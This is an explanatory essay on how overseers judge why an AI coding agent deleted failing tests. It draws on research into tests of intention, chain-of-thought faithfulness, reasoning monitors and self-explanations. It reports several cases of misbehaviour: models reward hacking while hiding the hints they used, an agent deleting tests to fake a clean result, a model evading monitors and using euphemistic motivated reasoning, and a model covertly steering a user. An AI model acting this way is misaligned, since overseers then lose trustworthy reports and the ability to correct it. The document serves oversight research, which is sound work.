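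A common worry is that interpretationism makes intentions too easy to have. David Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing beliefs and desires, whether or not it has real ones. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) reports that Chalmers accepts that quasi-beliefs are easy to have and uses the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as an example. This does little harm to oversight, because a quasi-desire for clean results would lead to the same deletions as a real one.

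Talking about a model's intentions can do harm when people forget that they are speaking loosely. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, remarks that we say a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed, and that this is harmless because nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. But overseers do ask models to explain themselves. An overseer may correctly predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it wanted a clean result, but that is no reason to think the agent can report that want accurately.

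Explaining a model's behavior by its aims also requires those aims to last long enough to predict something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found that models vary in how consistently they show coherent beliefs and certain intentions, depending on their size, later training and prompts. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether chatbots behave stably enough for goals to explain what they do, and reach only a tentative verdict. The answer may well differ between models, or between tasks for the same model, so an overseer needs evidence about the particular model and kind of task being overseen.

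### A test that does not ask the model

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that an overseer can test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to act once that outcome was guaranteed. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. But he does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed without it.

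In simplified form, an agent that chose action *a* over action *b* intended outcome *o* if

value of *a* ≤ value of *b* with *o* guaranteed

where the value of an action is how good the agent expects its results to be, by its own standards. The full definition lets several outcomes count together as reasons, and leaves out any that aren't needed to make the inequality true.

Suppose the coding agent values a clean test run at 10, and the effort of deleting the tests subtracts 1. Deleting them is then worth 9 and leaving them is worth 0. If the run were going to be clean anyway, leaving them would be worth 10, which is more than the 9 from deleting them, so the agent intended the clean run. Now suppose an agent cares only about tidy code, which it values at 3. Deleting the tests is worth 2 to this agent, and leaving them is worth 0 even if a clean run is guaranteed. It would delete them either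 way, so it did not intend the clean run.

Nobody can look up these values in a real model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. The overseer guarantees the outcome, runs the agent again and sees whether it acts differently. For example, the overseer could replace the failing tests with equally outdated tests that pass, so that the run passes without any deletion, and see whether the agent still deletes them. Guaranteeing other outcomes would help to separate the remaining explanations.

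| What the overseer guarantees | Agent that wants tidy code | Agent that wants a clean run | Agent that wants to hide a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run passes with or without the deletion | Deletes | Leaves the tests | Leaves the tests |
| A later clean-up will remove outdated tests | Leaves the tests | Deletes | Deletes |
| Nobody will see any test results | Deletes | Deletes | Leaves the tests |

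The table assumes that each agent has a single aim. If either tidiness or a clean run would be reason enough for an agent to delete the tests, it will still delete them when only one of the two is guaranteed. The overseer has to guarantee both, and if the agent then leaves the tests alone, the definition counts both as intended.

The test depends only on what an agent does, so it works even on systems that produce no language. Ward and colleagues apply it to an agent trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level as before, so getting the coin had not been its aim, though it had looked that way during training. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

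Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model told a user who feared a heart attack to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised chewing an aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the researchers suggest that it may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

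An overseer's guarantees could go wrong in the same way. The agent might not believe a note saying that nobody will see the test results, or might suspect a trap. Changing the tests is safer than adding a sentence about them. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition matches the one based on the agent's own values if the agent always makes the best choice after any change and changes course only when it gains by doing so. They think GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions. A model's outputs also vary at random, so one rerun proves little, and many reruns show what the model tends to do more than what caused the original deletion.

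The definition also doesn't count expected side effects as intended. Under it, an agent that deletes tests to get a clean run, fully expecting this to mislead the user, does not intend to mislead anyone, just as Bob did not intend to destroy the car. Lawyers have a wider notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. An overseer should want the wider notion too, because an agent that is indifferent to misleading people can do as much damage as one that sets out to do it.

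### Whose intention

The summary's author could be the network, the character it plays in this conversation, the developer that trained it, the operator that built the coding tool and wrote its standing instructions, or the user who set the task. Their goals are usually roughly the same, but Ward and colleagues describe a case in which they differ.

Researchers gave GPT-4 a standing instruction to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 suggested a long yellow fruit and invited the user to guess what it was. If the user mentioned an apple, GPT-4 kept hinting, and if the user mentioned a banana, it agreed and stopped. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say the word. The researchers, acting as the operator, wanted the same thing, but the user wanted advice about breakfast. The developer had trained the model to be helpful and harmless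 and had no aim concerning the word. The hint was clumsy as advice to the user but served the operator's purpose well.

The network has no lasting interest in bananas either, since a different instruction would have given it a different aim. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) offers an explanation. A network trained on many people's writing does not start with a single set of beliefs. The text so far narrows down the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author, and the network continues as that author would. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly argues that people are talking to a quasi-agent tied to one conversation and its memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware.

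Jonathan Birch doubts that the character is anything more than a projection by the user, partly because several models may take turns producing one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against Birch in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that characters could plausibly have minds. Even if they are right, the possible involvement of several models matters for oversight. If one model plans the work and another carries it out, the word "obsolete" and the command that deletes the tests may come from different networks.

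The intentions that count might be the developer's, since a developer is a group of people with ordinary intentions. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that a model's outputs can have meaning and truth-value through the intentions behind its design. Stone and Stojnić accept this for a bank's form letters, whose designers decided what each sentence would convey, but no designer decides what a chatbot's particular sentences will convey. A developer's general wish for accurate reports would make a misleading summary a malfunction, but it wouldn't explain why the agent deleted three tests.

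| Whose intention counts | Where to look for it | What "obsolete" is worth as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network's | Its behaviour across many tasks and instructions | One observation among many |
| The character's | This conversation and reruns of it | Testimony, if the character is stable, honest and knows its reasons |
| The developer's | Its training goals and published rules | Almost nothing, since the developer did not write the word |
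| The operator's | The standing instructions | Little, though the word may echo them |
| The user's | The request, or the user's own answer | Nothing, since the user can speak for themselves |

Whose intention counts depends on the purpose. The user's intention is the best guide to what the task was, and so to whether the deletion went beyond it. The character's intention is the natural place to look for the reason behind the deletion, and it is the only one about which the agent's stated intent could count as first-person testimony. But an overseer deciding whether to keep the agent in service has to know whether the aim will return, because the next user will be talking to the same network in a new conversation.

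The behavioural test can also help show whether the tendency comes from the operator's instructions or from training. If the instructions include "never finish with failing tests", the overseer can remove that line and run the task again several times. If the model stops deleting tests, rewriting the instruction may be enough. If it keeps deleting them under many different instructions, the tendency probably comes from training, and only the developer can remove it.

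## How far written reasoning reports what drove an answer

The word "obsolete" in the coding agent's chain of thought is useful evidence of why the agent made the deletion only if chains of thought tend to give the real reasons. Researchers have measured how often they do, usually by planting a reason for the model's answer and then checking whether the model mentions it.

### The hint experiment

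The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 questions and the model switches to the hinted option on 200 of them. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, it scores 25%. The other 800 questions don't count because the model didn't switch to the hinted option, so reasoning that omits the hint may not omit anything important.

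Some switches happen by chance, because models choose their words partly at random. If a model picks A 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it, the hint accounts for at least 30 of every 50 A answers, but we can't tell which 30. A chain of thought that never mentions the hint may belong to one of the other 20 answers. The score therefore describes a model's reasoning in general rather than any one chain of thought.

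Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct option was always A. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, but their explanations didn't mention the bias. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as evidence against the simple picture that the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. The models in the 2023 paper wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which might have made the reasoning more informative.

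### Low scores in 2025 and a wide range in 2026

The best-known test of these newer models appears in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. Some hints were more troubling than a professor's opinion. In one, the model was told that it had gained unauthorized access to a system, given the answer, and left to decide whether to use it. Claude mentioned hints of this kind 41% of the time, and R1 did so 19% of the time.

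Chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the omissions were not a way of saving space. Scores for mentioning the hints were lower on harder questions. Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its reasoning and therefore to report more of it. The scores rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

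Another experiment, on reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked), is closer to the case of the deleted tests. The researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a model sees a hint that fish increases cancer risk and writes a long argument for that answer without mentioning the hint. If training had rewarded the coding agent for clean test results regardless of how it got them, the agent might similarly write "obsolete" without mentioning the reward.

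Anthropic acknowledges that its scenarios were contrived and that it studied models from only two developers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of hints that a model mentioned ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and models mentioned 53.9% of the hints that appealed to someone's opinion but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. An overseer therefore can't assume that a rate measured for one model or one kind of influence applies to another.

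The measured rate also depends on how researchers classify the cases. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a small difference between two models' rates may not reflect a real difference between the models.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it when they answer. A keyword search can't establish this, because a model can mention a professor's opinion without saying it followed that opinion, and an answer has less room for such remarks. Still, someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint, and most customers never see a model's original reasoning.

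### Omissions and false reasons

Reasoning that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily false. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint experiment confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network carries out a vast number of operations at once, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out. If the agent deleted the tests both because they were out of date and because they were failing, its stated reason, "obsolete", would be true but incomplete.

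Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots to see whether the answer changed. If it did, the model had been relying on the text, even though the text omitted the hint. With the professor hint, the answer changed in roughly 20–40% of cases for one small Llama model, and mostly in under 20% for the other two models tested. They also found that a hint can work partly through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is A might lead a model to look for arguments for A, which might lead it to choose A.

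Another test sampled many answers to each question to calculate the probability that at least one of several chains of thought would mention the hint. With 16 attempts under the professor hint, the probability approached 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in hidden-looking data tags or in black squares marking the favoured option.

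Zaman and Srivastava take the increase under the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chance of at least one mention rises with more attempts for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. A model that mentions it in one run out of ten would do so at least once in 16 runs about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). An overseer usually has only the one run in which the agent deleted the tests.

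Leaving out a reason isn't the same as lying about it, and that distinction still matters for judging the agent. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether the deletion was safe. If the omitted reason was that the tests were failing, the overseer lacks the most important fact, whether or not "obsolete" was true.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

These low scores may be weak evidence about serious misconduct, because the hints were easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is A" can choose A without writing anything about it. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, studied hints that were harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

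The researchers chose mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the models had got wrong in all ten attempts. If a model got one right after seeing a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a made-up record of a code change, which gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

METR measured a clue's difficulty by asking the model for the clue's answer without letting it write any reasoning, and estimating how much probability the model gave to the right answer. METR counted a clue as trivial if that probability was 99% or more, and as requiring written reasoning if it was 1% or less. The three clues METR had copied from Anthropic's experiments were trivial for every model it tested.

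METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that models needed written reasoning to use. In just three of them, the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and METR thinks it may have mislabelled even those. So when a model had to write to use a clue, the text almost always contained evidence of what it had done.

METR used a more lenient standard than Anthropic. In one of METR's illustrations, a model works through the sum given by a clue but claims to have seen the numbers in a dream. This passes METR's test because the model shows the steps, but it would fail Anthropic's because the model misstates where they came from. When METR checked only whether models mentioned the clue, they did so unreliably, even with complex clues. This matters for stated intent because the calculation is part of how the model got its answer, while the remark about a dream is its account of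 why it did the calculation. METR's result gives an overseer reason to trust the calculation much more than the model's account of why it did it.

METR also tested whether a reader could detect that a model had used a clue. The reader was OpenAI's o3, which was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with trivial clues, which were often missing from the reasoning. One likely explanation is that a correct answer to a problem the model can't solve without the clue looks out of place after several failed attempts.

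Even a detector this accurate would raise many false alarms if misconduct were rare. If one run in 1,000 involved a hidden clue, the detector would usually catch it but would also wrongly flag about 38 other runs. The experiment was also artificial because METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had often ignored.

Deleting three files takes hardly any planning, so a coding agent could do it for a bad reason without writing that reason down, just as a model can choose answer A without writing down why. Keeping a fault hidden through weeks of changes would take more planning, and the agent would probably have to do some of it in text.

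But models can do more and more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute compared two OpenAI models on mathematics problems that they had to answer with no written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, where time horizon measures the difficulty of problems a model can handle by how long they take people. METR's reassurance covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing, and each such improvement leaves fewer of them.

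### What a monitor can detect

An overseer may not need a complete account of the agent's reasons if the text is enough to reveal misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) presents 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can detect misconduct from such text. They cover the three things that Bürger and colleagues separate, namely process, outcome and influence. OpenAI tests influence through interventions.

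| Kind | What researchers arrange | What the monitor tries to find out | A similar question about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A change to the prompt, such as an added hint, that shifts the model's answers | Whether the change influenced the answer | Did the failures lead it to delete the tests? |
| Process | A problem with only a few possible routes to the solution | Which route the model took | Did it open the test files first? |
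| Outcome | A task where a grader can check for a property such as cheating | Whether the model's output has that property | Did it get a clean result by cheating? |

OpenAI scores monitors by multiplying the share of misbehavior they catch by the share of innocent cases they clear. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

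In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. They also did better when the model had reasoned for longer. OpenAI found that a developer could sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability with reasoning that is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this takes a monitorability tax. But monitors did very badly on one test of whether models were reasoning about how to please the user.

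At that time OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, had not noticeably reduced monitorability in two large training runs, but it warned that this might change. In September 2026 it reported results for GPT-6 Astra on the same evaluations, with a few additions. Monitors learned less from Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when Astra's reasoning was longer.

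In a few tasks, Astra's reasoning left out what drove its answer even when it wrote at length. In one, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question and Astra's answers shifted towards it, but its reasoning seemed to support the answer on independent grounds. Its final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so an overseer can't assume that the reasoning always discloses more than the answer. Across all the evaluations, though, reading the reasoning was still much better than watching actions alone. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could also sometimes evade monitors when testers instructed it to.

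The evaluations have weaknesses. A hint test measures whether the reasoning reveals a harmless influence, so a monitor that finds hints may still miss sabotage. Researchers also have to discard questions on which the hint has too little effect, so they may compare two models on different questions from the same collection.

Tests of cheating avoid some of these problems but depend on knowing whether the model cheated. OpenAI includes coding tasks that are supposed to be impossible to pass honestly. If a task's limit on program length is too generous, a model may meet it with a valid solution. If the limit is far too tight, a model may reasonably assume it is a typo and say so before changing it. A grader that treats every pass as cheating will mark both as dishonest, and a monitor that correctly disagrees will lose points. When OpenAI examined Astra's results on a test of whether models ask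 before taking certain actions, it found that most apparent misses came from such mismatches between monitor and grader.

### Why one kind of evidence can't replace the other

Li and colleagues argue that it isn't safe to infer that a model's reasoning is unfaithful because a monitor failed, or that the reasoning can be trusted because a monitor succeeded. They present a case against each of these common inferences.

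The first is their study in which the jury of language models graded analyses of security flaws in code. The researchers also examined the activations of one of the models that wrote the analyses. They found a direction linked to identifying a flaw and suppressed it while the model worked. The model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is modest evidence that the reasoning step affected the answer, but the jury couldn't tell good analyses from bad.

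In one analysis, the model claimed that characters marking the end of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this unanimously. Two human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops at the same character, so the program reserves enough. The jury needed to understand the code better, and a more candid chain of thought would not have helped with that.

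In the second case, a monitor had to detect whether a supposed expert's opinion had changed a model's answer. It was right all 22 times, but every changed answer matched the expert's opinion and every unchanged answer was correct, so a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Li and colleagues tried seven ways of finding a small part of the network responsible for the effect, and none worked. Of the chains of thought, 73% mentioned the expert, but mentioning an influence doesn't prove that it worked in the way described.

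They therefore propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should list the links the claim depends on, such as the link from the model's computation to its reasoning, and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant. The evidence from the second study would justify the university using the monitor to flag answers swayed by an expert's opinion in similar cases, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

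These are small studies of particular models, and Li and colleagues accept that stronger monitors may do better. The examples show that faithfulness and monitorability can diverge, but not how often they do.

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar separation in six open models. In one example, a model openly relied on a data tag that contained the answer, and the monitor passed this as a reasonable use of the information. False alarms were more common than misses. For one model, the paper estimates that in 54.7% of cases the monitor raised an alarm even though the model had kept its answer despite the hint. This estimate multiplies the monitor's overall alarm rate by the rate at which the model kept its answer, so it would be too high if the monitor raised alarms less often in those cases. The paper attributes the false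 alarms to monitors that react to suspicious phrases instead of looking at what the model finally did.

### Reasoning towards a conclusion it already favours

A chain of thought can also mislead when it leaves nothing out. Psychologists call it *motivated reasoning* when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want, stressing the points for it and playing down those against. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish this from unfaithfulness, since a text could record such reasoning perfectly. The coding agent might really have asked itself whether the tests were obsolete, but noticed only the signs that they were. It would then have sincerely concluded that they were obsolete, though it would have concluded otherwise if the tests had passed.

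Howe and Carroll trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer certain answers, such as complying with harmful requests or choosing a smaller reward now over a larger one later. They also gave it written principles that called for the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and found more strained ways to claim that it was following them. In one case it reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

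They next used an untrained copy of the same model to judge whether the answers complied with the principles. In a growing number of cases, this monitor spotted a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake at most twice in about 60 cases.

OpenAI's finding that reasoning helps monitors may not conflict with this, because OpenAI used strong monitors, including GPT-5.6 Sol for the tests on Astra. A strong monitor can use the extra information and discount the excuses, while a weak one may believe them. Howe and Carroll point out that developers often use smaller models as monitors because they are faster and cheaper. An overseer using a smaller monitor could have it judge the agent's actions before and after it sees the reasoning, and check any verdict that changes from guilty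 to innocent.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for motivated reasoning inside the network. When a model gives the answer a hint suggests, it may have switched because of the hint, or it might have given that answer anyway. The chains of thought in the two cases can look much the same, especially if neither mentions the hint. The researchers compared answers with and without hints to tell the cases apart, then trained a probe, a small program that predicts which case applies from the network's activations.

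Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe predicted about as well as a small language model that read the whole chain of thought. At the end of the reasoning, the probe did better. Mirtaheri and Belkin could also tell from the activations which option the hint had favoured. This was easy at the start of the reasoning, nearly impossible in the middle, and easy again near the end, as if the model returned to the hint just before answering.

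So the network can contain evidence of a motive that a reader of the text would miss. But overseers don't yet have a ready tool for finding it. The study used three small models and a fairly weak reader, and a probe needs access to the network and many examples whose correct classification researchers already know. For the coding agent, researchers would need to collect many deletions and use reruns to establish which ones the failures had caused.

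GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, shows a hint of the same problem. In the supposedly impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganizing of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as a way round the restriction. OpenAI calls Astra's wording mildly euphemistic and consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, though not necessarily a deliberate attempt to hide anything. "Obsolete" could be a similar euphemism for "failing".

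### What an overseer may infer

How much an overseer learns from a chain of thought depends on how often models mention a bad motive when they have one. Suppose that, before reading the reasoning, the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent deleted the tests just to get a clean result. Suppose also that the reasoning would mention such a motive in 1% of the runs in which it played no part, perhaps because the agent considered the idea and rejected it. Bayes' theorem then gives these results:

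| How often the reasoning mentions the motive when it is the real one | Chance of a bad motive if the reasoning mentions it | Chance of a bad motive if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 20% |
| 25% | 86% | 16% |
| 90% | 96% | 2% |

The first rate is close to Anthropic's upper figure for reward hacks in most of its settings, the second is its average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the third is close to the best result in Young's study. All three come from multiple-choice questions, so the real rate for deleted tests could be quite different.

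A line such as "delete these before anyone notices" still justifies an investigation, but the top row gives a reason not to treat it as proof. When real motives rarely appear in the text, even a few misleading mentions can outnumber the accurate ones. The overseer should read on to see whether the agent acted on the idea, since a monitor that reacts to the phrase alone may wrongly flag an agent that rejected it. Rerunning the agent without that line could help show whether the thought affected what the agent did.

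Reasoning that mentions no bad motive is harder to interpret. If the model usually reports its motives, the absence of a bad one is reassuring, as in the bottom row. At the rates Anthropic found, it is very weak evidence of innocence. The evidence is stronger when the conduct would have required a long written plan, provided that the overseer can see the original reasoning and the developer hasn't trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Deleting three failing tests requires no such plan, so a chain of thought that mentions no bad motive does little to clear the agent, and an empty one does nothing.

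The agent's written reasoning gives an innocent explanation. That explanation deserves more weight if the agent worked it out in the text, for example by searching the program for anything that still used the functions the tests checked. The overseer can check such steps against the files and the command log. If the agent wrote only that the tests were obsolete, the overseer has to do that search before giving the claim much weight.

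## How far a model can explain its own conduct when asked

If an overseer can't tell from the chain of thought why the coding agent deleted three tests, they can ask the agent, which will probably give a reason that sounds sensible. Psychologists have known for decades that people's explanations of their own conduct can sound sensible and still be wrong, and researchers have begun to measure how far this is true of models.

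### The reasons people give

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that position had mattered, almost all denied it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such answers to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries sincerely give false reasons for what they did, and suggests that language models may do something similar.

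Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer "Why did you do that?" by working out what would plausibly make somebody do it. Their best evidence was that people who had only heard an experiment described tended to guess the same reasons that the participants gave. If an outsider can produce the same explanation, the participant may not have used any inside knowledge to produce it.

This argument also applies to models. A network trained on human writing has processed many explanations of why programmers delete tests, so it could write "they were obsolete" whatever caused the deletion. Researchers can make the comparison with outsiders too, by asking a second model to explain the first one's conduct.

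Other features of the human case don't carry over to models. Researchers can rerun a model with its input rearranged and no memory of the first run, but they can't do the equivalent with a shopper choosing stockings. The shopper also relies on memory, whereas a model questioned after a task usually has the whole record in front of it and processes that record with the same network that did the work. Some of the information that shaped the deletion may therefore still be available to it. Finally, training can change how a model reports on itself, by rewarding either accuracy or whatever answer people like to hear.

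### Explanations as predictions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the predictive score that Lewis-Lim and colleagues also used for chains of thought, and applied it to models' explanations of their answers. If the coding agent says it deleted the tests because they were obsolete, an observer who believes this explanation will predict that the agent leaves up-to-date tests alone even when they fail. The prediction will be wrong if the agent actually deletes any test that fails.

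In the experiment, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the gain in accuracy from the explanations divided by the largest gain possible. Suppose the predictor gets 14 of 20 guesses right without the explanations and 16 of 20 with them. Its accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.8, so the score is (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or 33%. If it got only 12 right with the explanations, the score would be −33%.

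Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37% when averaged over five predictors. The best result is only slightly better than the invented example, in which the predictor gets 4 of 20 cases wrong after reading the explanations. Part of the shortfall occurs because models answer the same question differently on different runs, which no explanation could fix. In the two models the researchers checked, this inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall. A predictor that always chose the most likely answer would have scored 78% for one model and 91% for the other, while the real explanations scored about 35% for both.

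Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and between 6% and 9% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models they list. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, that principle implied going straight on again, but the model chose to swerve and kill the men.

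The scores also varied by subject, from 43% for diagnosing diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas like this one. The low score on moral dilemmas is discouraging for oversight, because overseers mostly want explanations of conduct that raises a moral question.

These are also easier conditions than an overseer usually faces. The questions had two possible answers and a short list of relevant details, and the models had no obvious reason to misreport how they decided. They gave each explanation along with the answer, sometimes before it, whereas the coding agent would be explaining a past action to a suspicious questioner. Mayne and colleagues point out that their score is an average, which may not offer enough assurance where a single bad explanation could be disastrous.

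Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that a model's self-explanations made human participants better at predicting its answers, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the follow-up questions. The explanations also made participants more confident, which is good when an explanation is right but makes a highly misleading one more dangerous.

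### Training a model to report on itself

Developers mostly train models to be accurate about the world, not about themselves, so models may be able to report on themselves more accurately with training. Three studies from 2026 tried to improve models' self-reports.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. In one task, that part was a hint. In another, it was an instruction that framed a story about a quarrel as the user's own or someone else's. In the third, it was a description of the user's job or role, which might affect whether the model refused a request. Before this training, the model gave the right explanation 14 to 18% of the time when given only a few examples.

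Guo and colleagues ran the model with and without each of these cues, recorded what happened, and trained it on the correct explanations. The training also changes how the model behaves, so the explanations it is learning go out of date. They added a penalty for departing from the original behaviour, which reduced the change without stopping it. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model correctly described its new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for the quarrels and 63% for refusals, though every explanation in its training had described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

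On the hint task, the trained model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. Guo and colleagues also found signs that it used the same internal machinery to answer and to explain. When they copied activations from one run into another, the changes in its answers and explanations had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. But each model was trained and tested on only one kind of cue, and the researchers don't know whether the accuracy would hold for other kinds of question or in a model that had learned to deceive.

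Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied the harder problem where the overseer doesn't know what to ask about. They used seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each with a hidden behaviour, such as switching to French when a rare code appears in the prompt, and an eighth version with none. For each version, they compared the network's activations on its special training data with those on ordinary text to find a direction in the activations that represented what the model had learned. They then trained a small add-on that keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?"

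They asked each model 100 questions five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the behaviour. On average, the new method succeeded on 66% of the questions, compared with 39% for an earlier method that trains one add-on for use on many models. The earlier method succeeded on every question for some behaviours and on none for others. With the new method, 29% of all individual answers confidently described a behaviour the model didn't have, compared with 59% with the earlier method.

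Allowing five answers per question inflates both methods' scores. A model that named the right behaviour 20% of the time would succeed on about 67% of questions (1 − 0.8⁵) if its answers were independent. An overseer who didn't already know the behaviour would have to tell the true reports from the false ones. The method also needs the data that taught the model the behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński tried it only on behaviours learned from examples, not on those learned through rewards, such as a tendency to delete failing tests.

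The most telling limitation of the models' self-reports is that they often described the behaviour correctly but invented what triggered it. For example, a model might truthfully say that it switches to French but falsely add that it does so when the user greets it in Spanish.

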